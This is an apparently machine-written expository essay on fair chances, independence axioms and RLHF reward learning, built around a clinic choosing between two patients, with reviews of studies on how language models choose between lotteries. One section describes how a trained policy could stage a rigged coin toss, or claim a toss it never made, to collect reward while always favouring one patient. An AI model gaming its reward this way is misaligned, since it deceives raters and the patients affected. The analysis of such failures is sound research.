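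## When the rater can see that a fair chance was given

Comparisons could show that a rater values fair chances if they covered how the clinic chose as well as whom it chose. Ben goes untreated whether he loses a fair draw or the clinic favors Ana, but a rater might think the favoritism is much worse. So whether a learned reward misrepresents raters who value fair chances depends on what counts as an outcome. In training, that depends on what the record shown to the rater includes.

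### Broome's reply to Diamond

Broome defends independence against Diamond's example by describing the outcomes more finely. Each patient can get the dose outright or after a fair toss, which makes four outcomes instead of two. Write $A$ and $B$ for getting it outright, and $A_f$ and $B_f$ for getting it after a fair toss. Suppose a planner assigns a utility of 0.8 to $A$ and $B$ and a utility of 1 to $A_f$ and $B_f$. The toss then has an expected utility of

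$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 1,$$

against 0.8 for giving the dose outright. This planner is indifferent between the patients, strictly prefers the toss and satisfies independence. The earlier argument from indifference doesn't apply, because the toss is no longer a mixture of $A$ and $B$.

Stefánsson and Bradley apply Broome's method to Bob, who can go without his father's watch after fair treatment or after unfair treatment.

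But describing outcomes more finely can make almost any pattern of choices satisfy the axioms. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. Maurice can explain, however, that staying home looks cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. If we split "home" into "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering", the cycle becomes a consistent ranking, with the first at the top and the second at the bottom. If people may split outcomes however they like, no choices can violate transitivity or independence.

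Broome offered two remedies for this problem. The first is to count outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to allow every distinction but require people to be indifferent when a distinction gives no good reason for a preference. Fair chances seem to pass either test, because a patient who loses out through favoritism has an obvious complaint. But someone who thinks only results matter will deny that the complaint is a good reason, so neither remedy settles the dispute about whether the preference for fair chances is rational.

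Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, are skeptical of the whole strategy. They endorse the philosopher James Dreier's objection that a reason someone could have had for a choice may not be their actual reason. They also object that redescription protects an axiom by leaving it nothing to apply to. Their examples don't include Diamond's, but the clinic illustrates the point. If we mix the fair toss half and half with giving Ben the dose outright, Ana's chance falls to 1/4. Ben now gets the dose after a 25–75 draw instead of a 50–50 one, which is a different outcome under the redescription, so independence doesn't constrain the comparison. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would respond by keeping the expected utility rule and limiting the utility function instead.

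Developers have less at stake in this dispute. They can test Dreier's worry by asking raters to compare "Ana gets it after a toss" with "Ana gets it outright". If raters don't care, developers don't need to treat the two as different outcomes. A reward that treats every record as a separate outcome is the practical counterpart of an empty axiom, because it would fit any set of answers and predict nothing about records that nobody has compared. Developers also face a limit that philosophers don't, because a reward can reflect a difference between outcomes only if its input contains that difference.

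### A toss in the record

Suppose the record covers the whole run, including a coin toss. Let $A_t$ and $B_t$ be records in which the system tosses a coin and then treats Ana or Ben. Suppose raters pick a record with a toss over one without a toss 80% of the time, whichever patient gets the dose. The Bradley–Terry gap is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, so we can set

$$\hat r(A) = \hat r(B) = 0, \qquad \hat r(A_t) = \hat r(B_t) = 1.4.$$

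A policy that always tosses a coin now has an expected reward of 1.4, and one that always picks Ana has an expected reward of 0. The objective therefore ranks the two policies as the raters do, without any change to the averaging. The reward model must score the whole trajectory, because the final allocation alone doesn't show whether a coin was tossed.

It also requires the toss to be fair, and the record doesn't show that it was. Among policies that toss a coin on every run, expected reward ranks coins just as it ranked allocations in the original clinic. If $A_t$ and $B_t$ have equal scores, a fair coin ties with a two-headed one. If noise in the raters' answers has left $A_t$ ahead by 0.08, the two-headed coin beats the fair coin by 0.04. The top-ranked policy then stages a toss on every run and always treats Ana. Raters who value fair chances would probably think this worse than open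 favoritism, because it is also deceptive.

A robot would need a trick coin to do this, but software has easier ways. A system could toss repeatedly before the recording starts, or decide which patient is heads after seeing how the coin landed. A chatbot that writes "I tossed a coin and it came up heads" has only sampled a word, perhaps with very uneven odds. The reward itself does nothing to discourage these tricks. An exact tie in reward wouldn't push training toward them either, and a KL penalty would work against them if the reference policy never used them.

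The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty in Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. If one outcome is "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather", the theory requires an option that produces this outcome even when the weather is cold. Broome's finer outcomes would likewise require an option that makes "Ana gets the dose after a fair toss" certain. No such option can exist, because a toss that Ana is sure to win isn't fair. In training, however, a two-headed coin looks just like this option, because it produces the record $A_t$ every time.

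Developers can reduce the problem by running the draw outside the system. The system would first have to state which patient has heads, then call a random number generator that it doesn't control. The generator would write the odds and the result into a log. Raters could then score a 50–50 draw above a 99–1 draw. Expected reward is then enough, provided the log is accurate and raters, or an automatic check, take the odds into account.

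### Hidden sampling

Now suppose the chance comes from the policy's own sampling. The policy is equally likely to write "The dose goes to Ana" or "The dose goes to Ben", and the rater sees only the sentence it wrote. If that sentence names Ana, the rater can't tell whether Ben had a chance, because a policy that always chooses Ana would write the same sentence.

Take two raters, Elif and Greg. Greg cares only about who gets the dose, while Elif also cares about chances. If a policy gives Ana the dose with probability $q$, suppose they value the policy at

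$$W_{\text{Greg}}(q) = 1, \qquad W_{\text{Elif}}(q) = 1 + 4k\,q(1-q),$$

where the positive number $k$ measures how much fair chances matter to Elif. Both raters value a sure allocation to either patient at 1. Elif values an even split at $1 + k$, more than any other policy, and Greg is indifferent between all of them.

If the interface has no button for a tie, each rater has a 50% chance of picking either sentence. Any set $D$ of $n$ answers is therefore equally probable from both:

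$$\Pr(D \mid \text{Elif}) = \Pr(D \mid \text{Greg}) = \left(\tfrac12\right)^n.$$

A developer who starts out thinking a rater is equally likely to be like Elif or Greg will still think so after a million answers. Adding a third sentence, "Nobody gets the dose", wouldn't help, because both raters would rank it last.

Learning Dev's utilities would be enough to rank policies as he does, but no scores for the two sentences can rank the even split first, as Elif does.

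Stefánsson and Bradley propose a more principled version of Broome's method that could represent her. On their proposal, an outcome consists of what happened together with what the chances were. Ana's getting the dose would then have a score $r(A, q)$, and the policy's value would be

$$q\,r(A,q) + (1-q)\,r(B,q).$$

If both scores equal $1 + 4k\,q(1-q)$, this reproduces Elif's ranking exactly. But the score of each outcome then changes with the policy, as it does when we fold the KL penalty into the reward, so this isn't an expected reward in the usual sense. A reward model given only "The dose goes to Ana" can't calculate these scores.

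Developers can often find $q$. For a one-word answer, they can read the probability from the model and print it beside the response. For longer answers, many texts would give Ana the dose, so developers would have to sample repeatedly and count how many responses do. Raters who saw that number could credit an even split.

Without it, the developer has to pick a default. If the patients' claims are exactly equal, Greg loses nothing from an even split and Elif gains $k$. If Ana's claim is slightly stronger, so that treating her is worth 1 and treating Ben is worth 0.95, an even split is worth 0.025 less to Greg than always choosing Ana. Elif still prefers the even split if $k$ is more than 0.025. This is a decent argument for randomizing when claims are nearly equal, but it comes from the developer's uncertainty about the raters, not from the learned reward.

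Randomness from outside the system can be just as hard for a rater to see. If the clinic's staff shuffle the names on the form, a rater who doesn't know this might see only that the system favors whoever is listed first, and mark it down.

### A lottery in words

A chatbot can also answer, "Their claims are equal, so toss a coin." The whole lottery is then in the text, so the rater can judge it. Suppose raters prefer this answer 80% of the time over one that names a patient. Its reward is then about 1.4 points higher, and always recommending a toss has the highest expected reward. The policy doesn't need to randomize, since the clinic's staff will toss the coin.

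Expected reward is linear in the policy's own probabilities, but it needn't be linear in probabilities written inside a response. "Toss a coin" has its own score, which can be higher than the scores for "Ana" and "Ben", and "Give Ana an 80% chance" can have a different one. Raters whose preferences violate independence, whether because they care about fairness or for the reasons behind the Allais choices, can therefore express those preferences by comparing responses that describe lotteries.

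A chatbot gives Ana and Ben the same chances whether it recommends a toss or names a patient at random, but the recommendation scores 1.4 and the random naming scores 0. Some raters would agree with that ranking, because patients can check that an open toss was fair. Elif cares only about the size of the chances, so she would value both equally.

A model that learns to recommend lotteries may not learn to hold them. If the same model later runs the clinic's booking software, it may have to fill in a field that accepts only one name, where it can't recommend a coin toss. Raters might also like the coin toss merely because it sounds modest or avoids a hard decision. The reward model could then favor a toss even when one patient is much sicker. Developers can check for this by including patients with unequal claims in the comparisons.

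### Advice with uncertain results

Some responses create lotteries without mentioning chance. "First come, first served at nine tomorrow" is a fixed sentence, but nobody knows which patient will arrive first. To compare it with "Give it to Ana", a rater has to imagine what might happen, so the rater's answer already reflects an attitude to the gamble. Training averages over the sentences the policy might write, not over the possible arrivals, and each sentence has a score that covers all its possible consequences.

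This can also reveal ordinary attitudes to risk. Suppose one response suggests a treatment with an 80% chance of working as well as answer $z$ and a 20% chance of being as useless as answer $x$. Another suggests a treatment that is reliably as good as answer $y$. Carla, whose break-even chance is 2/3, picks the risky treatment, while Dev, whose break-even chance is 0.9, picks the reliable one. Their choices now differ, and a reward fitted to Dev's choices can rank the two suggestions as he does.

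The score's accuracy depends on how well the rater estimates the odds. If the rater doesn't know that Ana lives next door to the clinic, "first come, first served" looks fair when it isn't. The usual fitting method puts this mistake into the reward. Marklund and Van Roy instead try to separate people's goals from their beliefs. Raters in a hurry may also consider only the most likely result and ignore a small chance of serious harm.

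### Judging the decision or the luck

When a record includes both a decision and its result, raters could judge either. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, even if the ticket wins. Reward learning from clips normally assumes that raters prefer whichever clip contains more total reward. On that assumption, they would prefer a clip of someone buying a winning ticket to a clip of someone buying no ticket.

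Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters judge decisions instead. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected total reward from situation $s$ onward for a system that always acts optimally, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the same total if the system first takes action $a$. The regret of a clip $c$ adds up how far each action fell short of the best one:

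$$\text{regret}(c) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The model replaces reward with regret in the Bradley–Terry formula, so it predicts that raters will tend to pick the clip with less regret. Luck doesn't affect an action's regret because $Q^*$ is an average over everything that might follow the action. The best available action has zero regret even if it turns out badly.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two actions. The safe action always earns 0, while the risky one has an even chance of winning $w$ or losing 10. On average, the risky action earns 0.5 if $w$ is 11 and loses 0.5 if $w$ is 9, so it is the better choice only in the first case. In both cases, perfectly consistent raters who judge results prefer a win to playing safe and playing safe to a loss, so we can't tell from their answers which action is better. Raters who judge decisions prefer both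 risky clips to the safe one when $w$ is 11, even the clip that ends in a loss, and prefer the safe clip to both when $w$ is 9.

Knox and colleagues point out that judgments of decisions are in effect preferences between lotteries. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind are enough to identify a reward that has the right optimal policies, even if raters answer without noise.

The regret model helps less with fair chances. It measures each action against the highest expected reward, so it assumes that raters' preferences satisfy independence. If the reward depends only on who gets the dose, choosing Ana, choosing Ben and tossing a coin all have zero regret. The reward can also depend on the action itself. If the clip includes "toss a coin" as an action, that action can earn extra reward, which gives choosing a patient outright positive regret. But if the chance comes from the policy's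 hidden sampling, the clip contains only the action "choose Ana", and choosing by chance and choosing outright again have equal regret.

To test the model on people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned \$50 and hitting a sheep cost \$50, and both ended the run. Ordinary moves cost \$1 or \$2 depending on the road surface, roadblocks cost another \$1, and coins were worth \$1. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

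They gave both models the true rewards and measured how well each predicted people's answers, using a loss where lower is better. Guessing 50% every time gave a loss of 0.69, the total-reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses roughly correspond to giving people's actual answers probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%, so the regret model did better but still left most of the variation unexplained. When training data were scarce, rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often. With more data, rewards learned with either model always did.

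The van's world contained no chance. In such a world, the regret formula reduces to

$$\text{regret}(c) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big],$$

so someone who judges results, but looks ahead to where the van could go next, gives the same answers as someone who judges decisions. The study is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip, but it can't tell us whether they forgive bad luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the interface.

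Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, added chance to the delivery task. When the van entered a tunnel, it came out of another one at random. This was a good gamble far from the destination and a bad one close to it. Ten people answered each of three versions of the question:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"
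- "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to direct attention to where the van ended up.

Asking about decision-making moved answers slightly, but not statistically significantly, toward the regret model. Asking which path people would prefer to start with moved answers significantly toward regret, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had intended a different effect. In a version without chance, teaching people to calculate regret or total reward had a clearer effect. Wording alone therefore looks like a weak way to make raters ignore luck, though an experiment with 30 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

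Most developers don't fit a regret model. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) find that if raters judge decisions but developers treat their answers as judgments of reward, the fitted score approximates the negative of regret. An exact version of that score would have the same optimal policies as the true reward, although errors in the approximation can change them. They argue that chatbot fine-tuning can be understood this way. If raters do judge decisions, they should give a fair toss the same score whoever wins, which removes one reason for a system to rig it.

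### When a fair draw turns out badly

If raters judge results instead, they may blame a fair procedure for its bad luck. Suppose the dose works 60% of the time, whichever patient gets it, and the record includes whether the patient recovered. When the system chose the patient outright, raters give a recovery 1 and a failure 0, for an average of 0.6. When it tossed a coin, they give a recovery 1.2 because they like the fairness. But they give a failure −0.5, because leaving the choice to a coin now looks careless. The average after a toss is

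$$0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.4 \times (-0.5) = 0.52.$$

Choosing outright therefore has a higher expected reward than tossing, even if the same raters would have wanted a toss before anyone knew the result. Suppose the treatment works with probability $p$, and raters add a bonus $b$ to successes after a toss and subtract a penalty $m$ from failures after one. Tossing has the higher expected reward only if $pb > (1-p)m$. Fair draws are therefore most likely to be ranked lower where treatments usually fail.

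Rating with hindsight can also reward rigging the toss. Suppose Ana needs the dose slightly more than Ben, but raters still think the clinic should toss a coin for it. They score the record at 1 when Ana wins and at 0.6 when Ben wins, because the draw then seems to have gone wrong. Giving Ana the dose outright scores 0.7. A fair toss averages 0.8, but a rigged toss that Ana always wins scores 1. Part of the gap between 1 and 0.6 may be reasonable, since Ana's need is greater, but the objective can't separate that part from disappointment with the coin. A developer could end the recording before the coin lands, although raters would then be answering a question about a lottery.

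### When expected reward represents these raters

For raters who would rather hold a fair draw than give the dose outright, expected learned reward can rank the draw first if they have compared the relevant records, the reward model has learned from their answers, and one of these conditions holds:

- The response recommends the draw in words, and people outside the system carry it out fairly.
- The record includes the draw and its true odds, and raters don't mark it down too heavily when it turns out badly.
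- The response is a fixed text with uncertain consequences, and raters correctly estimate the chances it gives each patient.

It can misrepresent them in these cases:

- The chance comes from hidden sampling or from surroundings that the record leaves out. A fair draw can then at best tie for first.
- The record includes a draw but not its odds. A rigged draw can then tie with a fair one or beat it.
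- Raters penalize a fair draw for bad luck. Choosing a patient outright can then rank above it.
- Raters misjudge the chances that a response creates. An unfair procedure can then rank above a fair one.

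## How trained language models choose between lotteries

Even if a learned reward ranks a draw correctly, the trained model may not choose accordingly, so researchers have to offer models lotteries and record their choices. With gambles over money, recent models mostly follow expected value, especially when they reason before answering. When they allocate a scarce kidney, many propose a draw. It is much less clear whether preference training produced either habit, because models also learn attitudes to risk and fairness from human text.

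### Utilities of outcomes and of lotteries

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models value a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked models which of two they would prefer. They tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because answers varied, they usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a mean utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ to each outcome. The chance of picking one outcome over another depends on the gap between their means, measured against their combined noise:

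$$\Pr(\text{the model picks } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This model resembles the Bradley–Terry model, but it has normal noise and a separate amount of noise for each outcome.

They also fitted utilities to lotteries, such as a 50% chance of \$100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If \$100 has a fitted utility of 1 and nothing has −1, this lottery should have a utility of 0 under the expected utility rule. The average error, meaning the gap between the fitted utility and this expected value, was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The same pattern held when models had to infer the probabilities, with a correlation of about −0.68 between MMLU score and error. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should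 be an average over the possible candidates, weighted by how likely each is to be the winner.

If the error were zero for every lottery, the model's choices would satisfy independence, by the same algebra as for expected reward. A shrinking average error is weaker evidence, because the error could still be large for one kind of lottery. A model with a fair-chance preference would give an even lottery between "Ana gets the dose" and "Ben gets the dose" a higher utility than either outcome. The examples that Mazeika and colleagues give concern money and public events, so they don't test for this preference. A large error wouldn't prove a violation either, because a model that chose as Dev does would satisfy independence even though its utilities for gambles wouldn't match the gaps fitted to its choices among sure outcomes.

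### Gambles over money

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the independence axiom directly. A model first chooses between two options, such as \$30 and \$20. It then chooses between a 67% chance of \$30 and a 67% chance of \$20, with a 33% chance of \$10 in both cases. A switch in preference counts as a violation. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the four axioms more often than models that didn't.

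This example is an easy test, because the prompt tells the model to maximize its money and the \$30 option is never worse than the other. Even a person who makes the Allais choices would pass, so a failure probably indicates confusion more than an attitude to risk. Tak and colleagues got more informative results when they gave no such instruction. With reasoning switched on, the small open model Qwen3-4B gambled almost exactly when the gamble's expected payoff exceeded the sure amount. Anyone who always chooses by expected payoff satisfies independence for money. But a prompt telling the model to act mildly afraid was enough to stop it gambling entirely.

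*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports similar behavior in larger models. The table gives the share of trials in which each model took the gamble.

| Model | Gamble worth more on average | Equal | Gamble worth less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 32% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 26% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 28% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 38% | 9% |

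When the averages were equal, all four leaned toward the option without the gamble. This is mild caution, which independence allows.

Forcing a choice may also make a tie look like a preference. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), OpenAI's o3 said it was indifferent in all 200 trials where two options were mathematically equal and the prompt allowed that answer. Results from choices about money may not generalize to other settings. In the same study, an AI grader found expected-value calculations in 47% to 80% of answers about civilian scenarios, such as a business merger, but in only 20% to 32% of answers about military ones.

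By contrast, a 2026 study summarized in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) found widespread violations of the four axioms, though fewer when models reasoned for longer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models do worst on "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which says that adding a third option to a menu shouldn't change how someone chooses between the first two. Unlike the independence axiom, it doesn't involve mixing lotteries.

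### A common-ratio test

A harder test of independence is a relative of the Allais choices that psychologists call the common-ratio test. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, gave it to several language models. One version offers these two choices:

- \$3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of \$4,000.
- A 25% chance of \$3,000, or a 20% chance of \$4,000.

The second choice mixes each option in the first with a 75% chance of nothing, which divides every chance of winning by four. The independence axiom requires anyone who takes the certain \$3,000 to also take the 25% chance of \$3,000. Many people take the certain \$3,000 but then choose the 20% chance of \$4,000.

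Itzhak and colleagues varied the prizes, the wording and the order of the options. Their score is the share of answers that favor the smaller prize when it is certain, minus the share that favor it when it isn't. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 0.24 and its successor, text-davinci-003, scored 0.67.

A model can have a positive score even if its underlying preferences satisfy independence. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains that randomness in choices biases such tests against expected utility theory. Suppose a model maximizes expected utility but makes logistic errors, and the certain \$3,000 leads by 2 points of expected utility. The model picks it 88% of the time. Dividing the probabilities by four shrinks the lead to half a point, so the model then picks the smaller prize only 62% of the time. Its score is 0.26.

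Errors of this kind could therefore explain the 0.24. But if the model picks the better option at least half the time, they can't explain the 0.67, because the two shares would lie on the same side of 50% and the score couldn't exceed 0.5. On average, text-davinci-003 must have switched from mostly choosing the smaller prize to mostly choosing the larger one.

A score of zero can mislead too. A model that always answered "Option A" would get one, because the options appear in both orders.

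### Draws between patients

Two studies of kidney allocation come closest to the case of Ana and Ben. The first, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), described pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependents. Models could choose either patient or "flip a coin". They rarely chose the coin, and much less often than people did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models but still less than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

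Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found nearly the opposite. They asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients had the same medical prospects, but one had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs in the past. The models could choose Patient A, Patient B or "Decide Randomly". The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran seven of them both with and without reasoning. Across these 19 configurations, models chose the random option in 82.6% of trials. In an earlier study of people, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without the unhealthy habit, and only about 29% chose to randomize.

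One exception was Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose the patient without the habit and never randomized. The overall result held when the option was reworded as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance". Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the patients, who were otherwise identical in their study. That is plausible, but most of the models were also newer, which may explain part of the contrast.

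Neither study gives the models two patients with no relevant difference. Choosing a draw every time also doesn't show a preference for fair chances. A model that is indifferent between the patients and satisfies independence must also be indifferent between the draw and treating either patient, so it could pick the draw every time just to break the tie. A study could test for a strict preference by making the draw slightly worse, for instance by saying that the delay it causes will make the treatment a little less effective. A model that still chose the draw, while remaining indifferent between the patients, would violate independence.

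### Proposing a draw and splitting answers

A model that answers "flip a coin" every time is completely predictable, but the patients, Ana and Ben, get equal chances only if someone then flips the coin. Another model might never mention a coin but name Ana in half its answers and Ben in the rest. A third might always name whichever patient comes first on the form.

| Habit | Answers when Ana is first | Answers when Ben is first |
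|---|---|---|
| Proposes a draw | Always "flip a coin" | Always "flip a coin" |
| Splits its answers | Ana 50%, Ben 50% | Ana 50%, Ben 50% |
| Picks the first name | Always Ana | Always Ben |

If a researcher averages over the two orders, the last two habits look the same. But in the last row, Ben has no chance when the form lists Ana first.

Language models sometimes choose an option because of its position. Mazeika and colleagues found that when two outcomes were nearly tied, GPT-4o often favored the option labeled "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". They argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose, and treating it as a 50–50 preference improved the fit of their utilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also finds position bias when two investment portfolios are identical. The bias is harmless in that case, but it matters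 a great deal to Ben, whose outcome depends on the choice.

Models also tend to repeat the same answer when asked a question many times. In the first kidney study, 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. Dickerson and colleagues cite evidence that language models randomize badly in games such as rock-paper-scissors. So a model that readily recommends a random draw may be bad at running one by sampling its own answers.

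### The same model before and after training

Hosseini and colleagues think RLHF plausibly reinforces the preference for equal chances, because it penalizes answers that could look discriminatory, but they doubt that it explains everything. Models also rated allocation by past behavior as unfair, and reasoning made them, if anything, more likely to randomize. This suggests that the choice isn't just a result of how the question was worded, but it is weak evidence about where the choice came from. Preference training or the many discussions of medical ethics in human text could have taught the models to give fairness as a reason.

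Only a comparison of the same model before and after preference training can separate these explanations. Itzhak and colleagues designed their common-ratio test partly for such comparisons. Mistral 7B scored 0.03 and its instruction-tuned version 0.29, while T5 scored 0.09 and Flan-T5 0.17. The original GPT-3 scored 0.00. However, Itzhak and colleagues scored the untuned models by the likelihood of preset answers and the tuned ones by the text they generated, which could account for part of the increase.

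Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 avoids that problem, because Itzhak and colleagues describe RLHF as the difference between the two, though OpenAI may have changed other things as well. The score nearly tripled, when it should have fallen if training on an average reward taught models to satisfy independence in their own choices. Raters may have favored answers that sounded sensible to people, and many people like certainty.

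Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted a range of utility formulas to models' choices between lotteries. The best formula predicted 70% of the choices of Llama 3.1 8B and 94% of those of its Instruct version. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 75% and 83%. The training that produces the Instruct versions therefore seems to make choices more regular. Those choices may still violate independence, since the formula that best fits both Llama models doesn't assign each prize its own fixed utility. The Instruct versions were also trained on example answers as well as preferences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

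Wang and colleagues also say that the formulas fit RLHF-trained models poorly. But the two other models with poor fits are a mathematics model and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate the answers of its R1 model, and neither isolates the effect of RLHF.

In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B on data about harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, then asked the original and each copy about their attitude to risk. Most of the original's answers were "risk-neutral", while 98% of the answers from the copy trained on all three kinds of data were "risk-averse". That copy also invested less in a risky asset. Training on ethical questions can therefore change how a model treats gambles, even when that isn't the aim. This doesn't show that the model violates independence, because a risk-averse model can satisfy the axiom. The experiment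 also didn't test how models divide chances between people.

Dickerson and colleagues gave models the option of flipping a coin between patients, both before and after training. They fine-tuned four open models on the kidney decisions of 132 people, using 30 decisions from each person. None of the models chose the coin before training. All four often chose it afterward, but mostly not in the cases where people did. Over 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip in over 75% of the cases where the person had. The fine-tuning trained the models to copy people's decisions directly, without a learned reward or comparisons between answers.

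None of these comparisons tests whether preference training changes a model's attitude to fair chances.

### The missing experiment

Such a test would start from one model that has learned to follow instructions but has had no preference training. Researchers would set one copy aside and train three others with the same reward method, KL penalty and number of steps:

- The first would get ordinary preference data with no allocation cases.
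- The second would also get comparisons of "Ana gets it" and "Ben gets it" from raters who are indifferent between the patients.
- The third would get those comparisons plus others in which "toss a coin" is one of the answers.

Every copy would then face the same three tasks. In the first, it would name a patient, with the names presented in both orders. In the second, it would choose between naming a patient and proposing a draw. In the third, it would choose between treating a patient outright and holding a draw that slightly reduces the benefit. Using many pairs of names would keep a bias toward one name from being mistaken for a bias toward one patient's claim.

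If the untrained copy already proposed draws, the habit would have come from human text or earlier instruction training. If only the copy trained on ordinary preference data started proposing them, raters' general tastes, such as a liking for modest answers, would be the likely cause. If only the copy trained on coin-toss answers changed, the model would have learned what raters said about draws. The costly draw would then show whether it had learned a strict preference.

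The first task would test whether the KL penalty keeps the split between Ana and Ben near its starting point, as predicted for equal rewards, or whether noise in the raters' answers pushes it toward one patient. Researchers would need to repeat the training with fresh answers from the raters, because noise should push the split toward Ana in some runs and toward Ben in others.

Researchers would also need many answers to each question. With 100 answers, the margin of error for an even split is about 10 percentage points, so it is hard to tell from a 60–40 split. With 1,000 answers, the margin falls to about 3 points. If the model's weights are open and it answers with a single name, researchers can read the two probabilities directly instead of sampling.

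## What risk-sensitive and distributional objectives can repair

A developer who thinks the mean misranks some gambles can keep the learned reward and replace the mean with a risk-sensitive objective, which gives bad outcomes more weight. These objectives have a long history in finance, and researchers now use them to train language models. They can help with raters like Dev, who wants a high chance of an excellent answer before he'll risk a useless one. But a short proof shows that they can't help with raters who want Ana and Ben to have a fair chance.

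### Alternatives to the mean

Let $X$ be the learned reward of whatever outcome a policy produces. The usual objective is $\mathbb{E}[X]$. The main alternatives use other summaries of the distribution of $X$.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst cases. The developer chooses a fraction $\alpha$, such as the worst tenth, and everything better than that drops out of the score. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, write it as

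$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_{b}\Big\{\, b - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-X)^+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(b-X)^+$ is the amount by which $X$ falls short of a threshold $b$, or zero if it doesn't. The best $b$ sits at the edge of the worst cases. When $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the mean.

A quantile is the reward at a chosen point in the ranking from worst to best. The definition in Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, is

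$$Q_\tau(X) = \min\{x : \Pr(X \leq x) \geq \tau\}.$$

The median is the case $\tau = 0.5$. The 10% quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are.

Entropic utility passes each reward through an exponential curve before averaging, then converts the result back into units of reward:

$$U_k(X) = -\tfrac{1}{k}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-kX}\big].$$

A larger $k$ means more caution.

Spectral measures average all the quantiles, with weights $w(q)$ that the developer chooses:

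$$\rho_w(X) = \int_0^1 w(q)\,Q_q(X)\,dq.$$

A cautious developer puts the largest weights on low $q$, where the bad outcomes are. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the worst fraction gives CVaR.

First-order stochastic dominance compares two policies without scoring either. One policy dominates another if its reward is at least as high at every quantile.

The earlier choice shows how these objectives differ. One option always gives the sound answer $y$, with reward 2. The other has an 80% chance of giving the excellent answer $z$, with reward 3, and a 20% chance of giving the useless answer $x$, with reward 0. Always giving $y$ scores 2 under every objective in the table that produces a score.

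| Objective | Score of the gamble | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.4 | Gamble |
| CVaR, worst half | 1.8 | Always $y$ |
| 10% quantile | 0 | Always $y$ |
| Median | 3 | Gamble |
| Entropic, $k = 0.93$ | 1.5 | Always $y$ |
| Spectral, worst half weighted 1.5 and best half 0.5 | 2.1 | Gamble |
| Stochastic dominance | None | Neither |

### Which of them satisfy independence

Entropic utility is the logarithm of the mean of $e^{-k\hat r}$, divided by $-k$. It therefore ranks policies in the same order as the mean of $1 - e^{-k\hat r}$, the formula that fitted Dev's choices. With $k \approx 0.93$, it ranks every policy over the three answers as Dev does. This amounts to using ordinary expected reward with the scores transformed to reflect his caution.

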